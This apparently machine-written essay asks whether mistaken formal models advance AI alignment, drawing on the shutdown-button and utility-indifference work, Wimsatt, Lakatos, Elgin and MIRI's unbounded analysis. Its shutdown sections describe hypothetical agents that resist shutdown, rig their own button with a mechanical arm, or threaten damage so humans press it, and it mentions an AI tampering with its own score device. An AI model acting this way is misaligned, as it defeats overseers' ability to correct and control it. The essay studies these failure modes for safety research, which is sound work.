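# Do wrong formal models still advance the understanding of AI alignment?

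## The claim and the dispute it belongs to

*AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, describes the aim of AI alignment research as making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. There are competing definitions, some of them incompatible. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an overview of research priorities in AI safety, gives a common definition that requires an AI's goals and values, as well as its behaviour, to match what its makers intended. But scientists mostly don't know what goals or values today's systems have, if any, so in practice much research defines alignment simply as ensuring that AI behaves as intended.

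Some alignment researchers train and test existing systems. Others do theoretical work, and some of them replace informal ideas, such as "goal" or "accepting correction", with mathematical definitions from which they can derive consequences. This replacement is called formalization, and the resulting set of definitions and assumptions is a formal model.

People who build these models often expect them to be wrong. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues studied how to build an AI that accepts correction or shutdown by its operators. They thought it quite likely that the eventual framework would look nothing like their own, and they introduced their attempts as ones that "fail in enlightening ways". That phrase summarizes the claim in dispute, that a precise but mistaken model teaches more than careful informal discussion. Its defenders expect precision to expose assumptions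 that an argument needs but nobody had stated, to make disagreements checkable, and to yield counterexamples, which are cases that satisfy a definition but lack the property it was supposed to guarantee. Their opponents reply that such models use up scarce effort and focus attention on the wrong object.

### From a sentence to a condition

Few people would object to the sentence "the AI should not mind being switched off", but it gives an engineer nothing to check.

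To treat the problem mathematically, researchers need a way to represent an AI's preferences. They usually use a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. Since an agent rarely knows which outcome it will get, it multiplies each outcome's number by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. This sum is the action's expected value, and the agent picks the action with the highest one. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

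An agent with a shutdown button has a reason under almost any utility function to stop people from pressing it, because it can usually collect more utility by staying on. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) proposed removing this reason by adjusting the agent's utilities. Armstrong imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, watching an AI whose motives nobody fully understands. If the AI counts an explosion as no worse than achieving its goals, it has no reason to interfere with the detonator. The designers therefore shift the utility of the worlds in which the trigger fires until their expected value equals that of the worlds in which it doesn't. They need access to the utility function, but they don't need to understand it.

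Soares and colleagues carried the idea over to the button. For every action *a* the agent might take beforehand, they required that

$$E[U \mid \text{press}, a] = E[U \mid \text{no press}, a]$$

where *U* is the agent's utility function and *E* stands for expected value. Whatever the agent does, it expects to be equally well off with or without a press.

They met the condition by combining two utility functions. One, $U_N$, describes the normal task, and the other, $U_S$, rewards shutting down. Without a press the agent gets $U_N$. After a press it gets $U_S$ plus a correction:

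$$f(a) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - E[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

Suppose shutting down is worth 1 according to $U_S$. The agent watching the coin expects 5 if no press comes, so the correction is 5 − 1 = 4, and the agent gets 1 + 4 = 5 if a press comes. The correction depends only on what the agent did before the press, so it can't affect the agent's choice afterward, and the agent shuts down. Soares and colleagues also proved that this agent won't give up any normal utility to change the chance of a press.

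The theorem is correct, but the design still fails if the agent, instead of watching, can build a small mechanical arm that presses the button when the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected value given no press is 1 × 10 + 0 × 0 = 10. The correction raises the value of a press to 10 as well. Building the arm is therefore worth 10 and watching is worth 5, so the agent builds the arm.

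This agent satisfies the condition exactly, since it is indifferent to a press, but it also arranges its own shutdown whenever its luck is bad, which nobody meant by the English sentence. The behaviour looks harmless with a coin and an arm, but Soares and colleagues point out that an agent unable to reach its own button might commit itself to doing damage after every disappointment so that humans press it. The condition fixes the value of a press but leaves the agent free to choose which events cause one. The English sentence has the same gap, but it is much harder to notice there.

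### How a formalization can be wrong

A formal model can be wrong even if every proof in it is valid. Here, a model is wrong if it is inconsistent, rests on false assumptions, or captures a different idea from the one intended. The shutdown work contains an example of each.

A model is inconsistent when nothing could meet all its requirements at once. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that keeps its shutdown behaviour intact as it builds new machines. They also wanted it to pursue its normal task otherwise. Their construction uses a strict version of this second requirement, in which the agent, before any press of the shutdown button, acts exactly like one that cares only about the task and expects no press. Suppose it takes a little extra effort to make a new bulldozer obey the shutdown signal. An agent that preserves its shutdown behaviour has to make that effort, but one that cares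 only about the task and expects no press won't, so no utility function satisfies both requirements. Inconsistency is the easiest kind of fault to establish because a derivation is enough, without any evidence from the world.

Whether a model's assumptions are false is a question of fact. The 2015 model assumes that the programmers already have $U_S$, a correct account of what shutting down safely involves. The 2015 paper calls this unrealistic. An AI halfway through constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of its machinery at once, but if it spends days dismantling the work, it hasn't really shut down. One of the proofs for Armstrong's version assumes that the trigger is independent of everything that happened before it, so Armstrong recommended using something like a quantum measurement. A person's decision to press a button doesn't satisfy that assumption, because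 the person is watching what the AI does.

Many false assumptions do no harm because the conclusion doesn't depend on them. For example, the 2015 model gives the agent two actions with a single observation between them. No real AI is limited this way, but the problem with the arm doesn't depend on that assumption.

The arm shows a model capturing a different idea from the one intended. In standard engineering terms, as the Singapore AI Safety Institute explains, specification means defining the behaviour one wants, and validation means checking that the specification meets the needs of users, developers or society. Even subtle errors of specification can have unacceptable results when a system optimizes rigidly for what the specification literally says. For example, a chatbot trained to say things users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions. Mathematics alone won't reveal this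 fault. Somebody has to compare what the definition implies with the idea behind it and notice that they differ, and much of the dispute is about how reliably researchers do that.

### How much the claim asserts

The alignment researcher Adam Shimi gives the most direct defence of being wrong in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022): "Research advances through productive mistakes, not perfect answers." Shimi would not have bet on any alignment proposal then on offer but still thought the field was making progress. Shimi's historical examples include Copernicus, whose sun-centred astronomy did not at first predict observations as well as Ptolemy's. The phrase goes back to the mathematician Goro Shimura, who said that his friend Yutaka Taniyama was gifted at making mistakes in the right direction. Shimura tried to imitate him and found it quite difficult, so even in this anecdote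 good mistakes take talent, and precision doesn't guarantee them.

People who invoke productive mistakes can mean quite different things, and the evidence they need differs accordingly.

The most modest version of the claim is that some wrong models have helped researchers understand AI alignment. One case would establish it, if the record shows that the help came from the model and not from something else the researchers were doing at the time.

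A stronger claim is that wrong models *usually* help. Supporting it requires counting how many models helped, using a list that includes abandoned models and was compiled without regard to how they turned out. Stories from the history of science can't provide that count, since people retell the story of Copernicus because he turned out to be on the right track. Shimi doesn't make this claim either, and expects most of the attempts to be "garbage".

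Another claim is that researchers should formalize early, even when they expect to get it wrong. Testing this advice requires comparing what they learn with what they would have learned in the same time from informal argument, from experiments, or from waiting until the idea was clearer. Ideally, one would give similar teams the same problem and tell half of them to write definitions first. Even if wrong models usually help, the advice doesn't follow, since the help might be small and the effort large. The advice could also be sound if most wrong models are useless, as long as failures take little effort and the occasional success is large. Shimi's own position is close to this last view.

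Shimi's list of doubtful but useful projects also includes informal work, such as thinking about alignment through neuroscience, alongside formal work such as the power-seeking theorems. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021), which contains the best known of these theorems, was meant to clarify a disagreement over whether AI agents would tend to seek power. Shimi doubted that the theorems represented how real systems acquire goals, but credited the formalization with making such subtleties easier to see. That benefit is a reason to favour formal models, which the general case for productive mistakes does not provide, because people can also make productive mistakes in prose.

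### The opposing worry

Shimi had made part of the opposing case a year earlier on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for the field. In the comments on his post *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021), he remarked that a formalization seems much more serious and research-like than the fuzzy intuition underneath it. On this view, researchers care about the intuition itself, and the mathematical model is only a tool for clarifying it.

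That could go badly. A researcher might write down a rough definition, intending to fix it later, and immediately have properties to prove and special cases to explore. Colleagues can check the proofs, so the researcher keeps producing correct results, but checking proofs doesn't test whether the definition matches the idea. When someone finds a mismatch, the natural response is to patch the definition and write another paper in the same framework. After some years, there is a body of theorems and a group of people who learned the subject through it. Researchers who started out asking how to build an AI that accepts correction now ask which utility functions satisfy a certain equation, without anyone having decided to change the question.

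A defender might answer that every science starts with crude models and refines them. That works when the crude model is a rough version of the right one, as when a physicist starts with a frictionless ball and adds friction. Other models can't be refined this way. A complete table of the best move in every chess position would allow perfect play, but someone who studied it for ten years would learn very little about how a player with one minute left picks a move, and adding detail to the table wouldn't change that. If mathematical models of ideal agents are related to real AI systems in this way, refining them won't help researchers understand those systems. The researchers could even end up worse off than colleagues who never formalized anything, because their proofs would make them confident in mistaken beliefs.

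In the same exchange, adamShimi listed reasons why many in the field did not share what he took to be the older programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit where three of the 2015 shutdown paper's four authors worked. Turning all the relevant philosophy into mathematics might be impossible, and if advanced AI was coming soon, there probably wasn't time. If it came as neural networks like today's, the job would be to align those networks, not to write down a perfect design from scratch. Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that the institute had never aimed at a perfect design. He said its purpose had always been deconfusion, research meant to let people think about a topic without unknowingly talking nonsense.

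The arm refutes one proposed utility function, but that doesn't settle whether anyone learned something from it about AI systems that accept shutdown. Any mistaken model, studied for long enough, will yield discoveries about itself.

### Three questions for any formal model

Telling those two kinds of discovery apart takes the same three questions for successes and failures alike.

1. *What assumption or counterexample came out?* The answer has to be specific enough to write down and check. "We understand the problem better now" doesn't qualify. The arm does.

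2. *Did the mathematics find it, or did informal thought or an experiment?* Published papers are a poor guide, since authors tidy up the order of events and may attach a calculation to a worry they already had. It counts in favour of the mathematics if a derivation surprised the people who did it, or produced an objection that informal discussion had missed. An earlier statement of the same point in plain words counts against. The arm is an awkward case. The value of 10 does come from the equations, but Soares and colleagues themselves noticed that the agent's behaviour resembles an old complaint about evidential decision theory, the view that one should choose the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. The philosopher David Lewis had called this "an irrational policy of managing the news" in 1981.

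3. *Did a better model use it?* A later model might drop the exposed assumption, or treat the counterexample as a test it has to pass. Researchers might also use an impossibility proof to abandon a whole approach and build something else. Citing the earlier paper isn't enough, and "better" has to mean better at answering the original question. A recent model with no successor may still get one, but the longer a model goes without, the harder it is to call the mistake productive.

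## How a false model can lead to a better one

The idea that a definite mistake can be useful goes back at least to Francis Bacon, who wrote in the *Novum Organum* (1620) that truth comes more readily from error than from confusion. To investigate heat, he drew up tables of hot things, similar things that lack heat, and things that have it in varying degrees. He thought it better to then risk a first answer, that heat is a kind of motion, than to hold back. A new case is more likely to contradict a definite answer than a confused one, which people can stretch to fit.

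The remark supports writing definitions early less than it seems to, since Bacon risked his answer only after compiling the tables. It also leaves out how hard it is to locate an error. Someone whose answer clashes with the facts knows that something is wrong but not what, and may throw away the good part and keep the bad. The philosopher William Wimsatt, in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987), tried to work out when people can tell which part is wrong.

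### Which false models are worth having

Wimsatt distinguished seven ways for a model to be false. The first five run roughly from the least serious to the most.

1. The model holds only locally, and somebody applies it more widely.
2. It is an idealization. Nature never meets its conditions (there are no point masses, for example), but it approximates some real cases.
3. It leaves out one or more causes, though it describes the included ones roughly correctly.
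4. Its omissions distort the rest, so that two unrelated variables seem to interact, or two interacting ones seem independent.
5. It gives a "totally wrong-headed picture of nature", in which the interactions are wrong and many of the things don't exist.
6. It only describes or predicts data, and its users don't claim that its variables exist.
7. It fails to fit the data, and that may be all anyone knows about it.

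Wimsatt emphatically rejected the idea that every false model leads to the truth. He expected the most from idealizations and models that merely leave something out, and little from models that give a wrong-headed picture of their subject. The only use he saw for the wrong-headed ones was curve fitting, where people keep a model for its predictions without believing that its parts are real. He thought models used this way rarely help anyone correct an error.

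This limit matters for alignment. Someone who defends the 2015 shutdown model can call its utility function an idealization, because real systems have something like preferences and the model simplifies them. A critic who thinks that neural networks contain nothing resembling a utility function will call the model wrong-headed, and in that case Wimsatt's essay supports the critic. His list also doesn't cover definitions that capture a different idea from the one intended, which is how the shutdown model went wrong in the case of the arm. Wimsatt was mostly writing about models of organisms, which are meant to describe nature rather than specify what somebody wants to build.

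Wimsatt's main condition is that people must be able to localize a model's errors, which means tracing them to particular parts or assumptions. They can then change the faulty part and keep the others. He illustrated this at length with the early maps of genes on chromosomes. In his account, whether a model meets the condition also depends on the experimental and analytical tools available for studying it, so a useless model could become productive once somebody invents a way to test its parts.

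### What people do with them

Wimsatt listed twelve uses for false models. The most familiar is to start a series of more realistic models, but several others don't require anyone to improve the model.

One way to learn from a false model is to subtract its predictions from the observations and study what remains. Population geneticists do this with the Hardy–Weinberg model, which describes an infinitely large population that mates at random, with no mutation and no advantage for any gene. Frigg and Nguyen explain in *Mirrors Without Warnings* that if a gene comes in two variants, A and a, with shares *p* and *q*, the model predicts that the next generation will contain AA, Aa and aa individuals in the proportions *p*², 2*pq* and *q*². If A has a share of 0.6, the model predicts 36% AA, 48% Aa and 16% aa. Suppose a biologist instead counts 45%, 30% and 25%. Aa individuals are then 18 percentage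 points below the prediction, and something the model leaves out must account for the shortfall. The population might consist of two groups that rarely interbreed, or Aa individuals might die young.

Wimsatt warned that when data fit a model that omits some factor, the fit usually doesn't show that the factor is inactive. The factor may act in a way that doesn't change the pattern in those data.

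Researchers who can't get rid of false assumptions can also build several models of the same thing, each with different false assumptions, and look for results that hold in all of them. Such results probably don't depend on any one of those assumptions. The biologist Richard Levins put this as "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". If a result holds in only some of the models, researchers can compare them to find which assumption it depends on. The method works only if the false assumptions are independent. If a dozen models of AI agents all give the agent a utility function, comparing them can't show whether a result depends on having one.

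The use of false models closest to alignment work is modelling things that don't exist. Wimsatt asked why no species needs three sexes to reproduce. In his simple model, an animal has a probability *p* of meeting another fertile animal while it can mate, and each sex is equally common. If reproduction takes one animal of each of *n* sexes, its chance of finding all the partners it needs is (*p*/*n*)ⁿ⁻¹. For *p* = 0.5, this is 1 in 4 with two sexes, 1 in 36 with three and 1 in 512 with four. The model is false because no species needs more than two sexes, but it helps to explain why none does. Wimsatt compared it with engineering, where people model possible systems to reject bad ones before building them.

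The agent that builds a mechanical arm to press its own button is a rejected design of this kind. The fact that no such agent exists doesn't count against the model. But Wimsatt's calculation would be irrelevant if animals didn't meet roughly as colliding particles do, and the calculation for the arm similarly assumes a machine that chooses whatever action has the highest expected value.

### Finding the faulty step in a proof

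The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave the best-known demonstration of error localization in mathematics, in *Proofs and Refutations* (1976), a book written as a classroom dialogue. The class discusses Euler's formula for solids with flat faces, which relates the numbers of corners (*V*), edges (*E*) and faces (*F*):

$$V - E + F = 2$$

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2.

The teacher presents a proof that goes back to the mathematician Augustin-Louis Cauchy. Imagine that the solid is hollow and made of thin rubber.

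- Cut out one face and stretch the rest flat on a blackboard. One face is gone, so for the cube the sum is now 8 − 12 + 5 = 1.
- Draw diagonals until every face is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one face, so the sum stays at 1.
- Remove the triangles one at a time. Each removal takes away either one edge and one face, or two edges, one corner and one face. The sum again stays at 1.
- The last triangle has 3 corners, 3 edges and 1 face, and 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. Restoring the face that was cut out at the start gives 2.

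A student then brings in a solid picture frame with a square hole. It has 16 corners, 32 edges and 16 faces, and 16 − 32 + 16 = 0, so the formula is false as stated. Because the proof has separate steps, the class can trace the failure to the first step alone. That step relies on the unstated assumption that a solid's surface can always be stretched flat after one face is cut out. The frame's surface can't be, because it still runs all the way around the hole.

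Another solid breaks the proof at a different step. It consists of a small cube on the middle of a large cube's top face. It has 16 corners, 24 edges and 11 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces is 3. This solid stretches flat, but the large cube's top face is now a ring, and a line from the ring's inner edge to its outer edge doesn't cut it in two. The line adds an edge without adding a face, so the second step fails.

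To protect the formula, one student keeps redefining "polyhedron" to exclude each awkward solid, which Lakatos called monster-barring. Another retreats to a class of solids that seems safe. Lakatos preferred to make the faulty assumption a condition of the theorem, so that the formula covers solids that stretch flat after losing a face, provided that their faces have no holes. This condition explains why the formula holds for those solids. Mathematicians later showed that for a solid with *h* tunnels through it and no ring-shaped faces, the sum is 2 − 2*h*. This new formula correctly predicts a sum of zero for the frame, which has one tunnel.

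Here the wrong theorem exposed a specific assumption, which a better theorem then used. It is less clear whether the mathematics led to the discovery. Anyone can find that a picture frame is an exception by counting its corners, edges and faces, and Simon Lhuilier had published ring-shaped exceptions by 1813, the year Cauchy's proof appeared. The proof contributed a short list of places to look for the fault. Lakatos also simplified the order of events for his dialogue and put much of the real history in footnotes. And Euler's formula was only mildly wrong, since it was true of every ordinary convex solid and the corners, edges and faces it mentions all exist.

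### A premise that fell in October 2026

Error localization can also work across a whole literature, such as the one built on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem about formulas with *n* true-or-false variables. Each formula is a list of conditions such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", and the task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies all of them. Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that every algorithm needs exponential time, meaning at least 2^(*cn*) steps for some constant *c* above zero. A stronger version, SETH, says that the best possible time approaches 2ⁿ as the conditions get longer.

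On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced an algorithm that refutes both. Its exponent grows like *n* log log *n* / √(log *n*), which eventually drops below *cn* for every constant *c* > 0. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a second refutation, which an internal Claude model found. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one.

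Theorists had studied the hypothesis mainly for what they could derive from it. Lance Fortnow listed some examples in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). If ETH is true, then finding the largest clique in a network of *n* points, the largest group in which every point is linked to every other, takes time exponential in *n*. If SETH is true, then searching a large collection of vectors for an orthogonal pair can't be done much faster than by comparing every pair. Because the premise is stated in each theorem, anyone could tell on the day of the announcement which theorems were affected. Szeider pointed out one day later, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that if the result held, every lower bound conditioned on ETH or SETH had a false premise.

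That didn't make all the conclusions false, as Fortnow pointed out, and theorists had to sort them.

- Some fell along with the premise. According to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), the refutation yields faster algorithms for several other problems, including finding the largest group of points with no links among them. Swapping links and non-links turns this into the clique problem, so the exponential bound on cliques is false too.
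- Others may still be true but need a new argument. The bound on orthogonal vectors is one of these.
- For some problems the new algorithm makes no evident difference. The same paper looked at problems where the chosen points have to form one connected piece. The natural way to express "connected" in a formula takes on the order of *n* log *n* variables instead of *n*, and at that size the algorithm's advantage disappears.

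Much of the work behind the old theorems survives. A typical proof contains a recipe for turning any 3-SAT formula into, say, a network, so that solving the network problem solves the formula. Suppose the recipe uses ten points per variable. If 3-SAT with *n* variables takes at least *T*(*n*) steps, the problem on a network of *N* points takes at least about *T*(*N*/10). ETH supplied a value for *T*, but the recipe is still correct without it, and theorists can plug in another value. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (2026) asks how hundreds or even thousands of ETH-based bounds need to change, and turns to a hypothesis from 1990 that remains plausible. The hypothesis is roughly that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(*n*ˣ) steps for any *x* below 1, and OpenAI's algorithm is too slow to refute it. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT $\neq$ W[1]* (2026) uses a different assumption altogether. *Exhaustive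 Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) takes the refutations as a reason to look for bounds that need no hypothesis, although proving them for computers in general is far beyond current techniques.

Precision also mattered because a theorist who held only the informal belief that 3-SAT is very hard could have looked at OpenAI's algorithm and seen nothing to retract. Szeider calculated that the version with the best proven bound tries every possibility on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, and no computer could ever store an input that large.

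The case is still favourable to formal work. The assumption that failed had been stated explicitly, so finding the results that depended on it was mostly a matter of reading. If an alignment model lists "the agent has a utility function" among its premises and that premise fails, the affected results can be found the same way. When nobody has noticed a premise, there is no list of the results that depend on it. Relying on ETH made the affected results easier to find, but it didn't lead anyone to the refutation.

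### Can a test single out one assumption?

There is an old argument that error localization is impossible in principle. The physicist Pierre Duhem made it about physics in 1906, and the philosopher W. V. Quine extended it to all knowledge in 1951. Nobody can test a hypothesis *H* alone, because deriving a prediction *O* from it takes further assumptions about instruments, background conditions and so on. The logic of a failed test is

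$$(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n) \Rightarrow O, \quad \neg O, \quad \text{so} \quad \neg(H \land A_1 \land \dots \land A_n)$$

At least one of the assumptions is false, but logic alone isn't enough to determine which. A researcher can always keep *H* by giving up another assumption. If there is no other way to identify which assumptions are false, Wimsatt's condition can never be met.

Wimsatt called the thesis "a mythology among philosophers of science". He replied that electrical engineers locate faults in integrated circuits, mechanics and pathologists diagnose problems in particular parts, and scientists modify their models piece by piece every day. If this were impossible, he argued, there would be no technology, and no evolution either, because natural selection has to be able to change one trait without changing all the others.

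This answers less than Wimsatt suggests, since Duhem denied only that logic alone identifies the faulty assumption, and said that scientists rely on good sense to find it. But Wimsatt's examples do show what evidence can inform that judgment. A mechanic can test the battery separately. The biologist who found too few mixed individuals can count newborns. If mixed individuals are born in the expected proportion and are missing only among adults, early death becomes the better explanation, whereas a shortage at birth would favor separate breeding groups. The count relies on assumptions of its own, but the biologist can check those in other ways. Locating the error therefore depends on whether people can test a model's parts separately, which varies between models.

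The shutdown paper contains both kinds of case. The arm example reveals a fairly specific fault, which is that the agent can choose what causes a press. The bulldozer proof is much closer to Duhem's situation because it leaves open which of the two conflicting requirements to give up, or whether to stop describing the agent with a utility function. Soares and his colleagues had to use their judgment to decide.

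Researchers can also misjudge where a model's error lies in a predictable way. Wimsatt observed that researchers who explain a system by its parts usually simplify both the parts and the surroundings. When the model fails because of its assumptions about the surroundings, they still tend to place the error in the parts, which they know best, and make those more realistic. People who spend years refining a model of an agent and describe its environment in a line or two could easily make the same mistake.

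### Falsehoods that nobody means to fix

The philosopher Catherine Elgin argued in *True Enough* (2017) that some false models belong in science permanently and don't need to be repaired or replaced. She called them felicitous falsehoods, meaning inaccurate representations that still serve their purpose. One of her examples is the Hardy–Weinberg model. She denied that it is even approximately true, since no population is nearly infinite and real animals mate with whoever is close by. Biologists keep it because they can't tell how much migration matters without knowing what would happen if there were none. Elgin concluded that a model's acceptability depends on the understanding it gives, which doesn't require the model to be true.

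Frigg and Nguyen presented Elgin's argument as one way to resolve a paradox. Three claims look plausible but can't all be right: only truths are acceptable in science, scientific claims have to be taken literally, and much good science is literally false. Elgin rejected the first claim, but Frigg and Nguyen preferred to reject the second. On their account, a model comes with a key, a rule for translating features of the model into claims about the world. On a map with a scale of one millimetre to ten miles, Chicago and London are about 40 centimetres apart, and anyone who knows the scale reads this as 4,000 miles. The map is accurate for people who read it correctly, so it isn't a useful falsehood. In the same way, an infinite population in the Hardy–Weinberg model stands for one so large that chance fluctuations don't matter.

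Mäki (2009), in *Models and truth*, had already made the related complaint that Wimsatt was wrong to count deliberate idealizations as errors. Modellers often use them to isolate one mechanism, much as an experimenter shields an apparatus from disturbances, and the account of that mechanism may be true. So Mäki proposed judging a model part by part, with a commentary from the modeller on which parts are supposed to resemble the world.

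Elgin still has defenders. In *Abandoning Veritism*, Potochnik pointed out that scientists keep using the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that don't interact, even where more realistic treatments are available. If they wanted only truth, they ought to switch. Potochnik argued that they don't because the false assumption hides detail that would obscure the pattern they care about. She also observed that both sides now accept that idealizations help people understand things and that understanding requires some kind of accuracy.

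Whether Elgin or her critics are right, their debate applies to only some of the false models in alignment, because it concerns models that work and whose users know which parts to disregard. The 2015 paper's restriction to two actions is a falsehood of this sort, but the paper's utility function failed in a way that nobody would keep on purpose. The case for learning from that failure has to come from Wimsatt and Lakatos.

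Researchers also have to learn a model's key. Frigg and Nguyen describe engineers who drag a model ship through a tank to find out what forces a real one will face. The resistance doesn't scale up in proportion to size, because the water's viscosity affects small objects disproportionately. The engineers have a key for converting the figures only because people have studied the matter thoroughly. In most sciences nobody writes the key down, and students learn it through practice. Alignment researchers who model AI systems more capable than any that exist can't measure those systems. They can check their key against present systems, but they have to assume that it also holds for later ones, and that assumption should be listed with the other premises.

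## The deconfusion argument for formal work on alignment

MIRI's researchers thought that people were too confused about alignment to know what a solution would look like, and that studying machines nobody could ever build would help, an argument they usually illustrated with chess.

### Chess in principle

In the 1830s, the showman Johann Maelzel exhibited the Turk, a mechanical figure that seemed to play chess. Writing in the Southern Literary Messenger in 1836, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a man was hiding inside, but he also argued that no machine could play chess at all. He reasoned that gears can do arithmetic because each step follows necessarily from the last, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from any other, and the opponent can upset any sequence built into the gears. According to *Unbounded analysis*, an essay on the method MIRI used, Poe had identified what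 makes chess hard to compute but was entirely wrong that no machine could play it.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a program that would play perfectly. The machine lists all its legal moves, then every reply to each, and so on until every line of play has ended. It marks each ending as a win, a draw or a loss, then works backward, giving each earlier position the value of the best available move if it is the machine's turn, or of the move worst for the machine if it is the opponent's. Poe had not considered that a machine doesn't need to predict its opponent's move if it has worked out an answer to every possible one.

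Shannon also calculated that nobody could run this program. With about 30 legal moves per turn, a move and a reply give roughly 10³ possibilities, so a game with 40 moves on each side gives 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked a million lines of play per second would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. MIRI's researchers called this approach unbounded analysis, in which one asks how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power to see whether anyone understands it in principle. A practical solution can take much longer, and the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years after Shannon's paper.

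The practical program Shannon proposed searches a tree of moves and reasons backward, as the perfect program does. But it stops after a few moves and scores the positions it has reached, counting 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with some small corrections. If White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, White plays the move worth +1. The scoring rules came from the experience of good players. The perfect program couldn't supply them, because it distinguishes only wins, draws and losses, so being a queen ahead is no better than being a pawn ahead if both win.

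There was also a step between Poe and Shannon. By 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo had built a machine that could force checkmate with a king and rook against a king, whatever its human opponent did. This was enough to refute Poe's argument, and it needed only explicit rules for one simple ending, with no analysis of perfect play.

Poe also argued that the Turk could not be a real machine because it sometimes lost. He thought that once someone had found the principle for making a machine play chess, they could extend it to make the machine win every game. Shannon called this a non sequitur. Poe was reasoning about what machines can do in principle and ignoring how much computation they would need. Unbounded analysis is supposed to correct another of Poe's mistakes, but it encourages people to ignore limits on computation as he did here.

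### From chess to diamonds

In a 2015 essay on its approach, MIRI asked readers to imagine programming a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible. Nobody knew how to write that program, even for a computer that powerful.

A known brute-force method lets a machine pursue a score. The machine treats every possible program as a hypothesis about what produces its observations, discards those that contradict what it has seen, and gives more weight to the simpler ones that remain. It then takes the actions that these hypotheses predict will score highest. But each hypothesis is a black box that predicts what the sensors will show, and it contains no labelled carbon atoms for the machine to count. Giving the machine a score for diamond doesn't help, because its best plan is then likely to be to tamper with the device that produces the score. Even if somebody labelled the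 atoms, the labels would have to still apply after the machine discovered that atoms consist of protons, neutrons and electrons.

MIRI thought that designers would need to solve problems like this before building a very powerful AI, because testing wouldn't reveal every way it could go wrong. It cited a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One resulting circuit used the tracks on its board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Designers who had tested the search on a simulated board without radio waves would never have learned that this could happen.

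The argument is that people need to understand how a powerful AI pursues its goals before they run it, and that they don't understand this if they couldn't write the program even with unlimited computing power. So they should study the unlimited case, where engineering difficulties don't get in the way. MIRI expected the resulting concepts to be useful whichever AI design was eventually adopted, just as probability theory is useful to people who build very different kinds of AI.

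The step about unlimited computers is sound. Any program that works on a real computer would also work on an unlimited one, so people who can't write a program for an unlimited computer can't write one for a real computer either. But they may still be able to produce a capable machine by training it, without writing down how it works. Nate Soares (2018), MIRI's director, granted this in an update on the institute's research, pointing out that evolution had produced human intelligence without any model of the process. So the argument depends on the claim that safety requires an understanding that capability doesn't. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, a reply to experts who had reviewed MIRI's papers for a grant-maker, Soares (2016) guessed that this was the main disagreement. He and the grant-maker's advisers both expected people to build the first very capable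 systems without understanding the systems' reasoning well, but he was much more pessimistic about aligning such systems.

### Turning a fault into a requirement

Unbounded analysis can go wrong when assuming unlimited computing power removes the hard part of the problem. Suppose an AI wants to build a successor that shares its goals and must decide whether a proposed design is safe. With unlimited computing power, it could check by simulating the successor exactly. But a machine has to be larger than anything it simulates exactly, so each generation would be smaller than the one before, and the model would be no guide to an AI that improves itself.

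*Unbounded analysis* recommends writing such a fault down as a new requirement, here that the AI must be able to approve a successor without knowing exactly what the successor will do. This resembles Lakatos's advice to turn the assumption behind a counterexample into a condition of the theorem. MIRI went on to study agents that prove theorems about their successors, and found that they run into trouble with self-reference, because an agent has to trust proofs produced by a system like itself. This problem might only be a side effect of modelling the agent with logic. By 2016 Soares agreed with a reviewer that agents reasoning with probabilities most likely wouldn't have the problem, noting that people more or less manage to trust themselves, but he still wanted to turn that hunch into a theory.

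Researchers can also hide the hard part behind a symbol. They might define an agent that adds up all the effects of its actions, plus a term for whatever those actions do to its own hardware, and never explain how to calculate the term. *Unbounded analysis* recommends trying to write the program. Somebody who tries to code a chess player that picks the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" will manage to display the board, but will then discover that the phrase doesn't specify anything. An honest researcher can run this test on a whiteboard without proving any theorems.

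### What one person can pass to another

The aim of this work was deconfusion, which Soares illustrated with infinity. He recalled wondering at age ten how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, and what would happen if one subtracted infinity from both sides, which seems to leave 8 = 0.

Georg Cantor's definitions resolve the puzzle. Two collections have the same size if one can pair off their members with none left over. If eight items are added to the list 1, 2, 3, …, the new items pair with 1 to 8 and each old number *n* pairs with *n* + 8. Nothing is left over, so the size hasn't changed. Subtracting an infinite part has no single answer, because the result depends on which part one removes. Removing every number from the list leaves nothing, while removing every number above 8 leaves eight. Soares was not as good a mathematician as Cantor, but by twenty he had learned Cantor's concepts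 and no longer got confused.

His other main example was electromagnetism. Michael Faraday had good intuitions about it but could convey them only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell read Faraday and expressed his ideas in a few equations, which other physicists could then learn and build on.

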